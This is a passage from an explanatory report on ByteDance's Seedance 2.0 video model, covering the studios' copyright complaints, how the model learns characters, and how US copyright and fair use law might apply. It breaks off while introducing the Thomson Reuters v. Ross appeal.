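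There is some reason to think ByteDance did make a claim like this about testing. According to Ynetnews, the company also said that it respected "intellectual property and copyright protections" and had stopped the use of real people's likenesses. The BBC attributes nearly the same two points to an earlier ByteDance statement, separate from the one about strengthening safeguards. Both outlets were probably drawing on that earlier statement, which may have included the testing claim, though the BBC does not mention testing.

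That would also affect what ByteDance was responding to. Ynetnews presents the claim as a reply to the backlash and quotes the MPA's statement of 12 February, but does not mention Disney's or Paramount's letter. ByteDance may therefore have been answering the MPA before either letter became public. If so, the company already had a testing explanation on 15 February but left it out of the statement it gave to the world's largest news agencies.

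AFP reported, without attributing the description to ByteDance, that the model was available only "as a limited test version in China". A reader could easily mistake this for the same defence, but it describes who could use the model, not how the clips came about.

### The clips and the calendar

Whether the claim is true depends partly on which launch ByteDance meant. "Pre-launch" would ordinarily mean the five days between the test release on 7 February and the official launch in China. Ynetnews read it more broadly, endorsing the claim on the ground that the model was still in limited testing in China and had not been formally released worldwide, though it also gave 6 February as the date of the official launch. That reading stretches the word "testing" too far to be useful, because it covers almost any clip made in February, including those made after ByteDance had published an announcement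 headed "Official Launch".

Several well-known clips appeared during the five-day test. Ruairi Robinson's clip of Cruise and Pitt fighting was on X by 11 February. Information Age reproduces a 10 February post by Carlos Santana, who used Seedance 2.0 to show the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, and an 11 February post whose author credited an app called ChatCut. The clips of Stephen Chow were also circulating during the test. On 11 February, before the official launch, *ByteDance debuts Seedance 2.0 beta with lifelike AI video* (2026), from the small technology site Technobaboy, noted that the model could make close copies of existing content, "even IP-protected ones".

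In their March letter criticizing ByteDance, Senators Blackburn and Welch wrongly listed the Cruise and Pitt clip among those that appeared in the 24 hours after the launch. Robinson had posted it the day before the launch.

The people known to have made these clips were outsiders, such as Robinson and the media founder Pan Tianhong, rather than engineers testing the product in private. Some of those with access to the test had large audiences and could publish what they made. Stephen Chow's agent, Chris Chan, complained about this. According to The Standard's *Bytedance latest AI model raise copyright concerns*, Chan believed that the creators had already profited and asked whether the platform let users generate and publish such videos without oversight.

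No press report of these clips names a ByteDance employee as the maker. Netflix later accused official ByteDance accounts of promoting clips based on *Bridgerton*, but promotion alone would not show that ByteDance made them.

The testing explanation fits much less well after 12 February, because by then ByteDance had released the model in its consumer apps. Information Age found it in Jianying, for example, open to anyone with a user ID from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The magazine reports that users in China made most of the videos.

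The clips are harder to date. The BBC found one in which Anakin Skywalker and Rey from *Star Wars* fight with lightsabres, but did not say when it was made. A clip that surfaced on 16 February could have been a week old. The MPA wrote in its letter of 20 February that its review of social media "continues to reveal examples of Seedance producing material that clearly infringes". This shows only that the MPA was still finding clips, which people could have made earlier. But the association, as Axios quotes it, was counting from when ByteDance "began rolling out Seedance", a week earlier, and more people had gained access since the test. It would be very surprising if all the clips it found had come from the first five days.

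ByteDance's own statement also suggests that the problem was not confined to a test that had ended. If it had been, the company could have said that the released version was already safe instead of promising stronger safeguards.

### What testing could explain

Testing is a reasonable explanation for the missing filters. A developer may give testers a model before finishing the software that refuses certain prompts, so people see results that the finished product would block. On 31 March, almost seven weeks after the launch in China, The Next Web (2026) reported that CapCut would block the unauthorised generation of copyrighted characters. This is consistent with the testing explanation, since the filter may not have been ready in February.

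ByteDance's decision to launch anyway weakens this defence. Companies run tests to find problems, and this test had already exposed some publicly. ByteDance was clearly paying attention, because it had suspended the face feature by 10 February. TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) attributes the suspension to concerns about privacy and ethics, not copyright. In the same few days, Chan had publicly raised the copyright question, and clips of famous actors were spreading on X. Two days after the suspension, ByteDance released the model to a much larger public.

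The testing claim could hurt ByteDance more than it helps. If the clips came from the test, ByteDance had them, or could easily have found them, before it decided to launch. Sony's lawyer inferred wilful infringement from the lack of visible guardrails "at launch", and ByteDance would find it harder to call that lack an oversight if its own test had just produced infringing clips. ByteDance could fairly reply that five days is too short to build a filter for every studio's characters, but that wouldn't explain why the launch could not wait.

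The claim that the clips came from testing does not answer the allegation about training. Testers prompt a model that its developer has already trained, and asking for Darth Vader does not teach it what he looks like. Some testers may have uploaded pictures of the characters as reference inputs, which would explain particular clips. Where they did not, the model's ability to depict the character must have come from material that ByteDance chose before any tester had access. The training allegation would therefore depend on the same evidence even if every disputed clip dated from the test.

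### Was the controversy deliberate?

The consultant Rui Ma, by contrast, suggested that the controversy was part of ByteDance's strategy for distributing Seedance, in comments to the South China Morning Post that Ars Technica relayed. This is an outsider's opinion, and no published internal document supports it.

The idea is plausible because the publicity was so valuable. AFP's report on the complaints also cited a Swiss consultancy, CTOL Digital Solutions, which called Seedance 2.0 the most advanced video model available and said it had surpassed OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1 in practical testing, so coverage of the copyright dispute also promoted the product. Clips of unknown characters would not have had that effect, because viewers can judge an imitation of Tom Cruise or Spider-Man only if they know the original.

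NBC News' *ByteDance responds to copyright infringement concerns with Seedance 2.0* compares the dispute with the launch of Sora 2 in autumn 2025, when users made clips of James Bond, Pikachu and Nintendo's Mario. Within a few months Disney had signed a three-year deal that let OpenAI use its characters. An executive at ByteDance could have concluded that Hollywood studios would license their characters even after complaining. The Decoder reported Warner's complaint that AI companies infringe first and add protections later, and commented that OpenAI had done this more than once.

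Other facts fit Ma's theory less well. A company courting controversy had no obvious reason to shut down the face feature within three days, since that feature had produced the test's most talked-about demonstration. The dispute also brought a government investigation in Japan and threats of litigation in the United States, and The Decoder reported rumours that the copyright complaints were delaying a further stage of the release. ByteDance might still have wanted the attention and underestimated the consequences.

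Ynetnews, the source of the testing claim, agreed with ByteDance that the clips came from testing, but also wrote that they had spread in "what appeared to be a coordinated wave". It offered no evidence of this, and striking clips often spread quickly without coordination. Still, a genuine test could also be planned publicity, since a company can choose testers who will show the results to millions of people. ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0 on a consumer platform with influencers among the users, which made publicity likely whether or not anyone at the company wanted a fight with Hollywood.

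## How can a video model produce Spider-Man, and what does that show about its training?

A video model can draw Spider-Man without storing any films, because training adjusts the numbers inside the model until it can produce his costume from a few words. If a user got a clip of him from words alone, ByteDance almost certainly trained the model on pictures of the character, though those pictures need not have come from a studio's films. If the user uploaded a picture of Spider-Man first, the clip shows very little about the model's training.

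### From noise to video

ByteDance's fullest public account of its method is *Seedance 1.0* (2025), a technical report by its AI research team, ByteDance Seed, on the first version of the model. That version is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. Seedance 2.0 probably works similarly, but ByteDance's report on it hardly describes the design.

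Training begins by compressing the video, because raw video has three colour values for every pixel of every frame, too many for the main network to process efficiently. A separate network, the encoder, replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames (3,072 numbers) with 48 numbers, which makes the clip 64 times smaller. A matching decoder can turn those numbers back into video that looks much like the original.

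Each clip also needs a caption. ByteDance trained another AI model to write detailed captions that cover what moves, what the camera does, and what the main characters and the setting look like.

The training software then mixes noise into the compressed clip. ByteDance used a method called flow matching, and the usual formula for the mixture is:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

Here x is the compressed clip, ε is random noise, and t is the noise level, from 0 (a clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The main network receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates ε − x, the difference between the noise and the clip. The software compares this estimate with the true difference and slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this for a very large number of clips and noise levels.

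When t is close to 1, little of the picture is left, so the network has to rely mostly on the caption. If many captions mention Spider-Man, or a man in a red and blue suit with a web pattern, and the clips keep showing the same costume, training will change the weights until the model produces that costume from those words and has thus learned the character.

To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise and uses the user's prompt in place of a caption. The network makes its estimate, the software removes a little of the noise, and these steps repeat until the clip is clean. The decoder then turns it into video. The same prompt produces a different clip when the starting noise changes.

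Seedance 1.0 rewrites the prompt before any of this happens. Users tend to type short requests, but the video model learned from long captions, so a language model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B expands each request into a detailed caption. Someone who types "Spider-Man on a rooftop" may therefore be sending the video model a full description of his costume without knowing it. ByteDance's report does not explain how the language model handles character names.

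### What ByteDance has disclosed about its training data

In its report on Seedance 1.0, ByteDance said it gave priority to "ethically and legally sourced content from diverse public and licensed repositories". "Public" could mean that nobody owns the copyright, or only that anyone can watch the video online, which is true of film trailers and many illegal uploads. The report does not name the repositories or give the number of clips or the share that ByteDance had licensed. It does list animation among the genres the company wanted to cover.

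According to the report, ByteDance prepared the videos with software that cut long ones into clips of at most 12 seconds, cropped out logos, watermarks and subtitles, and discarded blurry or badly composed footage. It also filtered out pornography and explicit violence. The report mentions a "compliance prescreening" without saying what that involved, and it describes no filter for copyrighted characters.

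Some of this preparation makes the model's output less useful as evidence. A garbled watermark in a generated clip can reveal where the training footage came from, but a model trained on cropped footage is unlikely to produce one. ByteDance also grouped near-identical clips and kept only the best of each group. Removing duplicates is known to reduce exact copying, but it does little to stop a model from learning a character, since two different scenes with Spider-Man are not duplicates.

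ByteDance published its report, *Seedance 2.0*, in April 2026, two months after the studios' letters. The report is almost entirely about the model's performance and doesn't disclose where the training data came from. However, in a comparison with rival models on video editing, *Seedance 2.0* reports more accurate results for "well-known IP references" (IP means intellectual property). The ByteDance team had evidently tested the model on recognisable properties and considered accuracy in copying them a strength. This doesn't prove that those properties were in the training data, because a model can copy a picture it has just received.

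### In what sense does the model contain Spider-Man?

A trained video model stores what it learned about Spider-Man across a great many numbers, called weights, which also help it draw other things. Searching the weights would not turn up a film file or a picture of him that opens in an image viewer. The model can run on a computer that holds none of the training videos.

It can still be reasonable to say that the model contains a work, most clearly when it has memorised that work. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses the term memorisation for "verbatim or near-verbatim copies of certain training examples". When a user enters a prompt the model associates with a memorised picture, each step of noise removal moves the output towards that picture. Anyone with the right prompt can get the picture back, so for practical purposes the model holds a copy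 of it.

Learning a character is usually different from memorizing an image. A model trained on thousands of pictures of Spider-Man can show him on a bicycle in a place where none of those pictures showed him. It has learned what the pictures had in common, such as the mask and the web pattern, and may be unable to reproduce any one of them. A studio that owns the character can still object, but a new scene with Spider-Man is much weaker evidence that the model was trained on a particular film than a near-copy of one of the film's shots would be.

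### Experiments with famous characters

An experiment with SpongeBob helps to show how much a model needs to see before it can draw a character. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) describes a test of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. CommonCanvas drew SpongeBob when given only the prompt "SpongeBob SquarePants", and the paper's appendix contains more examples.

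The paper says that SpongeBob was absent from the training data, but one panel of its own figure is labelled "dataset instance", so the data apparently did include at least one picture of him. Such a picture could easily be included because a photographer can put a Creative Commons licence on a snapshot of a SpongeBob toy, although the licence covers only the photographer's rights and not Paramount's. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn SpongeBob without a collection of episodes, but not that it can draw a character it has never seen. The first finding is more relevant to ByteDance. The evidence is a few sample pictures, and the paper gives no success rate.

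The result also suggests that if ByteDance retrained Seedance without any Paramount film or series, the new model might still learn SpongeBob from toys, costumes and fan art. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and limit what a model produces, because removing material from the training data does not guarantee that it will disappear from the output.

In a much larger test, Sony's AI researchers gave 14 image generators 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*). Some prompts named the subject. For the others, a language model wrote a description or a list of keywords without the name. The prompts without names still produced recognisable intellectual property 27 to 28 per cent of the time on average.

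For example, the paper shows 56 attempts to generate Wonder Woman, half of them from prompts that left out her name. The generators refused 15 times and produced her in 40 of the 41 pictures they made. Even if all 28 prompts with her name worked, at least 12 of the successes must have come from descriptions.

Famous subjects also appeared 1.7 times as often as less famous ones. This could be because the generators had seen more pictures of them in training, or because the AI model that judged the pictures recognised them more easily. On a separate set of test images, that model was right only about 68 per cent of the time and tended to identify characters that were not there, so the true rates may be lower. Sony is also an interested party, since Sony Pictures was one of the studios that wrote to ByteDance. The test did not include Seedance, Seedream or any other ByteDance model, and Hoag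 and colleagues say they did not set out to assess how developers trained their models.

### Three ways to get Darth Vader into a clip

A viewer who sees only a finished clip often cannot tell how the model was able to produce a character. If someone posts a 15-second Seedance clip of Darth Vader walking down a spaceship corridor, the model may have learned to depict him in training. The user may instead have uploaded a picture or film clip of him as a reference, or described him in enough detail for the model to assemble him from the description. The clip can also result from a combination of these.

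Uploading a picture is the easiest way to get a close likeness. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) used each of 250 images of 50 copyrighted subjects to generate a new still, with a setting that controlled how much of the original survived. A second model then turned the still into a video. The paper compares these with 250 videos that a model made from text alone, which it treats as free of copyrighted material because that model "never observes a reference image". But that model's training data could have included the same subjects. The benchmark can test whether software detects uploaded pictures, but it isn't designed to test whether a model was trained on copyrighted subjects, which is what Disney and Paramount complained about.

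A better test for the studios would use a short prompt with no upload, such as "Darth Vader walks down a corridor". If the helmet, chest panel and cape all came out right, the user could not have supplied those details. Software that rewrites prompts might have added "black helmet", but that phrase fits many helmets, so an accurate copy of Vader's would have to come from training. Seedance 2.0 also generates sound together with pictures. If the clip had Vader's mechanical breathing and the prompt hadn't requested it, the training data probably included video of him with sound, not just photographs of toys, though that video could be a fan film.

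The result of a detailed description is harder to interpret. One sentence can describe SpongeBob quite fully, as a square yellow sponge with big eyes, a red tie and brown shorts, and a model that had never seen him might draw something close. Vader's mask is too complicated to describe that fully in a sentence, so if a 30-word description produces the exact mask, the model must have filled in the rest from what it had learned. The Sony test used detailed descriptions, which the language model had written to match particular characters.

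A generic prompt would remove most of this doubt. If users asked for "a menacing warlord boarding a spaceship", without mentioning a mask, armour or a name, and the model kept producing Vader, the description could not explain the resemblance. The model would have formed a strong association between that kind of villain and Vader. This would also weaken ByteDance's suggestion that users were responsible, since these users would not have asked for Vader.

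A studio would need a near-copy of a particular shot to show that ByteDance had trained on a particular film. For example, a text prompt about Vader in a corridor might produce the scene near the end of *Rogue One*, with the same framing and lighting and the same rebels in the same places. The studio could then run the prompt again with different starting noise. If the same shot kept coming back, the model had probably memorised it, whereas a different corridor each time would show that the model had learned the character but not necessarily the scene.

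Comparing famous characters with invented ones would be useful. *AnimationBench* (2026), a test of video models that includes Seedance 2.0, uses 10 existing cartoon characters and 30 that its creators designed to avoid "potential training bias of video models for popular characters". A studio could similarly upload front views of Vader and of a newly invented villain and ask Seedance to show both from behind. The model would have to make up the back of the new villain's helmet. If it got the back of Vader's right, it must have learned that detail from something other than the uploaded image.

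The published passages of the studios' letters do not describe tests like these, and the social media posts behind them seldom include the full prompt and a list of uploaded files.

### The *F1* shot and the rooftop fight

In a March letter to ByteDance, Senators Blackburn and Welch described a content creator who posted a clip from *F1*, Apple's 2025 racing film, beside "a near-exact copy generated by Seedance" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The creator claimed that the model had reproduced the film's most expensive shot for nine cents. The senators cite an NBC News article for this, so their evidence is a news report of one person's post.

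The letter does not say what the creator gave the model. If the creator used only text, this would be better evidence for the training claim than any example in the published parts of the studios' letters, because a written prompt can hardly specify the position of every car and the path of the camera. If the creator uploaded the shot and asked for a new version, the model copied what it had just received, and the result doesn't show whether *F1* was in the training data. An upload seems more likely, because the creator wanted to match an existing shot and Seedance 2.0 accepts video clips for that purpose.

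Nine cents is the price of imitating a finished shot, whereas the film-makers had to design theirs, put cameras on cars and drive them. The difference in cost may matter to a studio worried about cheap copies, but it does not help decide between the two accounts of how the model learned.

Aron Peterson, the software developer who found matching stunt footage on Seedance's website, suspected that someone had made the Cruise and Pitt fight by filming the stuntmen from several angles and generating a clip for each. The clips were then "stitched together", according to his blog post, which Pajiba quotes. Stitching would not have been necessary, because Seedance 2.0 can put several shots into one clip and the fight lasts 15 seconds, the longest clip it can make.

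ByteDance's own test results fit part of Peterson's theory. Its graders gave the model 2.64 out of 5 for how closely it copied movement from an uploaded video, while it scored 3.79 in tests of editing existing footage. If the fight really follows the stuntmen blow for blow, the clip was therefore more likely made by editing the footage to replace the men and the background than by asking the model to imitate their movements. No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm*, however, says the clip is not a traditional deepfake made by "pasting faces onto stuntmen". The two accounts are partly compatible, since a diffusion model can generate a whole new picture while following the movement in a video.

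Robinson, who posted the fight, may have typed only the two-line prompt and uploaded nothing. If so, and if Peterson's match to the stunt footage is real, the model must have reproduced that footage's choreography from its training data. That would be good evidence of memorisation and would matter to whoever owned the footage, but it would not show that ByteDance had trained on anything belonging to Disney or Paramount.

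### "Self-evident" and "pirated library"

Paramount's lawyer called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained its models on the studio's intellectual property. If people made the clips from text alone, the inference is strong for the characters, because a model that had never seen Dora or the Ninja Turtles would be very unlikely to arrive at their designs by chance. Pictures of them are also so common online that a company collecting video on ByteDance's scale would have had to work to keep them out, and its report on Seedance 1.0 describes no such effort. The number of clips in circulation gives Paramount some further support, since it is unlikely that every user uploaded a picture first. But some could have, because uploading is one of the model's main features.

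We can't tell from this inference which copies ByteDance used or how it obtained them. The model could have learned what SpongeBob looks like from full episodes, trailers that Paramount itself had posted, short clips on social media or home videos of children in costume. ByteDance could have licensed some of the videos, downloaded them from public websites or taken them from pirate sites, and the generated clips of SpongeBob might look the same. These differences could affect whether the training was lawful.

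Disney's phrase "pirated library" has the same weakness, and it is also misleading as a description of the product. When a user asks for Darth Vader, ByteDance's model draws him rather than looking him up in a collection of films, though the practical difference is small for someone who wants a clip of him.

The Seedance 1.0 report describes a stage that encoded video clips before training and packed them together with their captions. The encoded clips were compressed copies that the decoder could turn back into watchable video. If ByteDance prepared the data for Seedance 2.0 in the same way and included Disney films, it had something like a library of Disney clips on its own computers, though not in the product that users received.

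Whether any of that material was "pirated" depends on where ByteDance got it, which a generated clip of Darth Vader cannot show. The useful evidence would be ByteDance's download records, licences and list of training videos, but it has published none of these.

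## Would the studios' claims succeed under American copyright law?

If American law applies, Disney and Paramount would very probably prove that clips of Spider-Man or SpongeBob copy characters they own. Proving that ByteDance is liable for those clips would be harder. Less than six weeks after Disney's letter, the Supreme Court sharply limited when a company is liable for its users' infringement, so the studios would want to show that ByteDance itself copied the characters. The claim over Seedance's training is the least predictable, because judges disagree about fair use and ByteDance has not disclosed where its training videos came from.

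### What a clip of Darth Vader copies

One Seedance clip can involve most of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, as JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) explains. Generating a video of Darth Vader makes a copy, putting him in a new scene makes a derivative work, and showing the video to the public is a performance. The owner's exclusive rights also include public display.

Disney would first have to show that copyright protects Vader himself, apart from the stories of the films. Courts in California use a test from *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about a man who sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable by consistent traits wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The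 Batmobile passed even though its design had changed over the years, because it was always a bat-themed, crime-fighting car full of gadgets.

Disney has won a case by arguing that someone else's characters failed this test. Denise Daniels claimed that Disney's film *Inside Out* copied her Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each represented an emotion. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled against her. The court held that anyone may use the idea of giving each emotion a colour, and that the Moodsters had changed too much between versions to count as recognisable characters.

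Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu and SpongeBob would easily qualify for copyright protection as characters, since each has a fixed and unusual appearance. Live-action characters in ordinary clothes are harder cases. A clip of an old man in a dinner jacket granting favours may show only a stock gangster, unless his voice, words and setting identify him as Vito Corleone of *The Godfather*.

The studio must then show that the clip is substantially similar to its work. Courts in the Ninth Circuit make two comparisons. In the first, which is meant to be objective, the court sets aside elements anyone may use, such as a villain in black or a spaceship corridor, and compares what remains. In the second, a jury decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the two works similar overall. Paramount's lawyer wrote that Seedance's output was "often indistinguishable" from the originals, which is a closer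 resemblance than the law requires.

A clip can infringe even if it is short and copies no plot. In 1995 a federal court in Los Angeles ordered Honda to stop showing a 30-second advertisement in which a well-dressed man and his companion escape from a villain's helicopter in a sports car. The advertisement had its own story and never named James Bond, but the judge found that MGM would probably prove Honda had copied the character, even though several actors had played him. A 15-second clip that shows SpongeBob's exact face and gives his name is an easier case.

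Some clips would still be lawful. A parody that uses SpongeBob to mock the series has a good claim to fair use, but a clip that simply gives him a new adventure has a weak one. Such differences will probably force studios to litigate each alleged infringement separately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer quoted in the article, objects that a user may alter what the machine produces, and that nobody infringes "before you're done painting". That objection is weak against the clips in Disney's letter, because users had already posted them.

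### Did ByteDance or the user do the copying?

A studio can win a claim of direct infringement without proving that the defendant meant to infringe or even knew about the infringement, but in most federal courts it must prove that the defendant did the copying. Lawyers call this requirement the volitional conduct rule. For example, if a customer copies a novel on a shop's self-service photocopier, the customer made the copy, not the shop.

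ByteDance's best precedent is a 2008 decision about the cable company Cablevision, which let customers at home record programmes on machines in its own buildings. The appeals court in New York held that the customer had made the copy, because the system responded automatically to commands. ByteDance could argue that its servers also run automatically, and that a clip of Vader exists only because somebody typed his name. In its February statement, ByteDance referred to unauthorised use "by users", which fits this defence well.

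The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Cablevision's customers recorded programmes that television channels had supplied. When someone types "Darth Vader", ByteDance's model supplies the helmet, the cape and the breathing. Justice Antonin Scalia drew a similar distinction in a 2014 dissent about Aereo, a service that streamed broadcast television. He wrote that a copy shop does not choose what its customers copy, but a video-on-demand service such as Netflix chooses its catalogue.

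By arguing that Seedance came "pre-loaded" with Batman, Warner is trying to put ByteDance on the Netflix side of that line. ByteDance did choose the training videos, and the model can draw Batman because of what they contained. But Netflix picks each film it offers, while ByteDance may have gathered video in bulk without anyone picking Batman. Also, no finished Batman clip exists until a user asks for one.

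In a 2019 case about photographs on the property website Zillow, the Ninth Circuit said how a plaintiff can prove volitional conduct. The company must have exercised control beyond the general running of its site, selected the material, or instigated the copying. The result for Seedance would probably depend on what the user had entered:

- If the user uploaded a picture of Vader and asked the model to animate it, the user selected the material and instigated the copying. ByteDance looks much like a copy shop.
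- If the user typed only Vader's name, the user instigated the copying, but ByteDance's model supplied everything that copyright protects. The studio has a good argument that ByteDance made the copy.
- If the user asked for "a menacing warlord" and got Vader, the user neither chose him nor supplied him, and it is hard to see who but ByteDance could be the direct infringer.

If Seedance 2.0 rewrites prompts as version 1.0 did, the studio's case about names becomes stronger, because ByteDance's own software may be describing Vader's costume.

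Warner could also use "pre-loaded" to argue that the trained model is itself a copy of its films, a claim that would not depend on what users do. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed artists to pursue a claim of this kind against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but did not decide whether the artists were right. The theory is most convincing for scenes that a model has memorised and can reproduce, and much less convincing for a character whose general appearance it has learned.

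Netflix's accusation about official ByteDance accounts does not raise this difficulty. If ByteDance staff posted clips that copied *Bridgerton*, ByteDance itself displayed and distributed them, no matter who wrote the prompts. But that argument would cover only the posted clips, not the far larger number that users made.

### Liability for users after Cox v. Sony

If a court decided that users had made the clips, the studios would have to rely on secondary liability. The main form is contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. When Disney sent its letter on 13 February, courts in California could hold an online company liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures against it. A letter with many examples was a good way to establish that knowledge.

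The Supreme Court changed the rule on contributory infringement on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Some subscribers to Cox's internet service were sharing pirated music. Over about two years, a company working for Sony Music sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that identified subscribers by their internet addresses, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. An appeals court overturned that award but still held Cox liable for wilful contributory infringement, according to TechSpot's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable*. The Supreme Court then rejected that liability as well.

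In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that contributory liability "cannot rest only on a provider's knowledge of infringement" and a failure to do enough about it, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). The provider must have intended people to use its service for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* gives the only two ways to prove that intent: the provider "affirmatively" induced the infringement, or it sold "a service tailored to infringement". All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two did not accept Thomas's reasoning, so IPWatchdog calls the decision 7–2 while others call it unanimous. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have kept a broader test, according to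 the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

This is a serious problem for the studios. If 163,000 notices did not make Cox responsible for its subscribers' infringement, letters from five studios and the MPA would not make ByteDance responsible for what Seedance users do. Seedance is also unlikely to count as "tailored to infringement". Cox's service did not, because it had substantial lawful uses, and Seedance has them too, such as making an advertisement from a company's own product photographs.

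That leaves inducement, which usually means advertising a service for infringement or otherwise encouraging it. Netflix's evidence could matter a lot, because the *Bridgerton* posts could show customers what ByteDance wanted them to do with the product. The MPA's "feature, not a bug" accusation rests mainly on the absence of safeguards. The Supreme Court said in *Grokster*, a 2005 case about file-sharing software, that a failure to filter could not prove inducement by itself but could support other evidence of intent.

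*Cox* does not protect ByteDance if ByteDance made the clips itself. Cox only carried files between its customers, whereas ByteDance's computers generate every Seedance clip. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* lists generative AI among the services that the ruling could affect. The ruling may lead studios to claim direct infringement, which does not require intent.

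Vicarious infringement, another form of secondary liability, remains available to the studios. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to control the infringement and profits directly from it. ByteDance can refuse a prompt or block a clip. The studios would still have to show that their characters drew paying customers to Seedance, not just that the product made money overall.

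### Was training on the studios' films fair use?

Training a video model involves copying whole films or clips onto the developer's computers, which infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence. If ByteDance had no licence, it would plead fair use, which it would have to prove. A court would weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it ByteDance copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

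A fair use case about Seedance would probably depend mostly on purpose and market harm, the first and fourth factors. The second factor favours the studios because films and cartoons are highly creative. Copying them whole would usually count against ByteDance on the third, but judges have accepted that a developer may need complete works to train a model.

A court weighing the purpose of the copying asks whether it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose and did not merely replace the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, called the training of a language model on books "exceedingly transformative" and held that it was fair use. Wallis (2025) summarises the ruling as permission to train on books that Anthropic had legally bought. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from pirate websites and kept them as a permanent library, and Alsup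 held that this was not fair use. The company later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria in the same federal district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the 13 authors suing had produced too little evidence of market harm. He wrote that training without permission would often be unlawful if plaintiffs brought better evidence. The two judges also disagreed about piracy. *Training on Trial* (2026), an article in the Journal of the Copyright Society, notes that for Chhabria the unlawful source of the books "was not determinative".

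Disney's phrase "pirated library" therefore matters more under Alsup's approach. If ByteDance downloaded Disney films from pirate sites and kept them, Disney could win on those copies even if training on lawfully obtained films would have been fair use. Under Chhabria's approach, the source of the copies would be one consideration among several. Both are trial judges, so neither ruling binds other courts.

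A developer could also face legal claims for taking videos from YouTube. A federal judge in New York has refused to dismiss a proposed class action that accuses Runway, another AI video company, of scraping user-posted videos from the site, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The suit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which among other things forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A claim under that rule can succeed or fail regardless of whether the copying was fair use. The fact that anyone can watch Paramount's trailers on YouTube without paying therefore doesn't mean ByteDance was allowed to download them.

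#### How the studios could prove market harm

Judges have considered three kinds of harm under the fourth factor. The most obvious is that the model's output replaces the original work. The studios are better placed on this point than the authors in *Bartz*, who did not allege that Anthropic's chatbot gave users infringing copies of their books. Alsup said the case would have been different if they had. Disney and Paramount have complained about recognisable copies from the start. Even so, a 15-second clip of SpongeBob is a poor substitute for watching the series. It competes more plausibly with official short videos and with anything the studios might license to other AI companies.

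The second kind of harm is lost licence fees. Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost fees for training, since a developer owes them only if training without a licence is unlawful, which is the question the court is trying to answer. Disney would do better to point to the licensing market for generating its characters. Its 2025 deal with OpenAI showed that an AI company would negotiate for that right.

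The third is market dilution, the idea that a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals without copying them. Chhabria took this idea seriously, but Alsup dismissed it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. The United States Copyright Office leaned towards the dilution theory in 2025, but the law professor Edward Lee argues in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* that counting harm from non-infringing works in the same genre would be unconstitutional.

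The federal government has since taken the AI companies' side. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a statement in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, citing the country's "strong interest" in whether training on written works is fair use. The department called the dilution theory "deeply flawed", according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits. The department also argued that courts should analyse a model's training and its output as separate uses. Matthew Sag, a law professor, thinks the department's whole conclusion is based on that separation.

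The studios do not need the dilution argument, because the clips they object to copy their characters. The proposed separation of training from output would hurt them more. If a judge accepted it, Disney could still use clips of Vader to prove its output claim, but not to show that training had harmed its market. The government's statement is an argument and doesn't bind the court, and Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump’s administration just sided with OpenAI* points out that the statement covers only text. ByteDance could use the same reasoning, but it could not say that the government had endorsed training on films.

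#### The first appeal ruling

The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit decided a case between Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, and Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a rival search engine. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross had hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, and the contractor had used thousands of those headnotes as questions.

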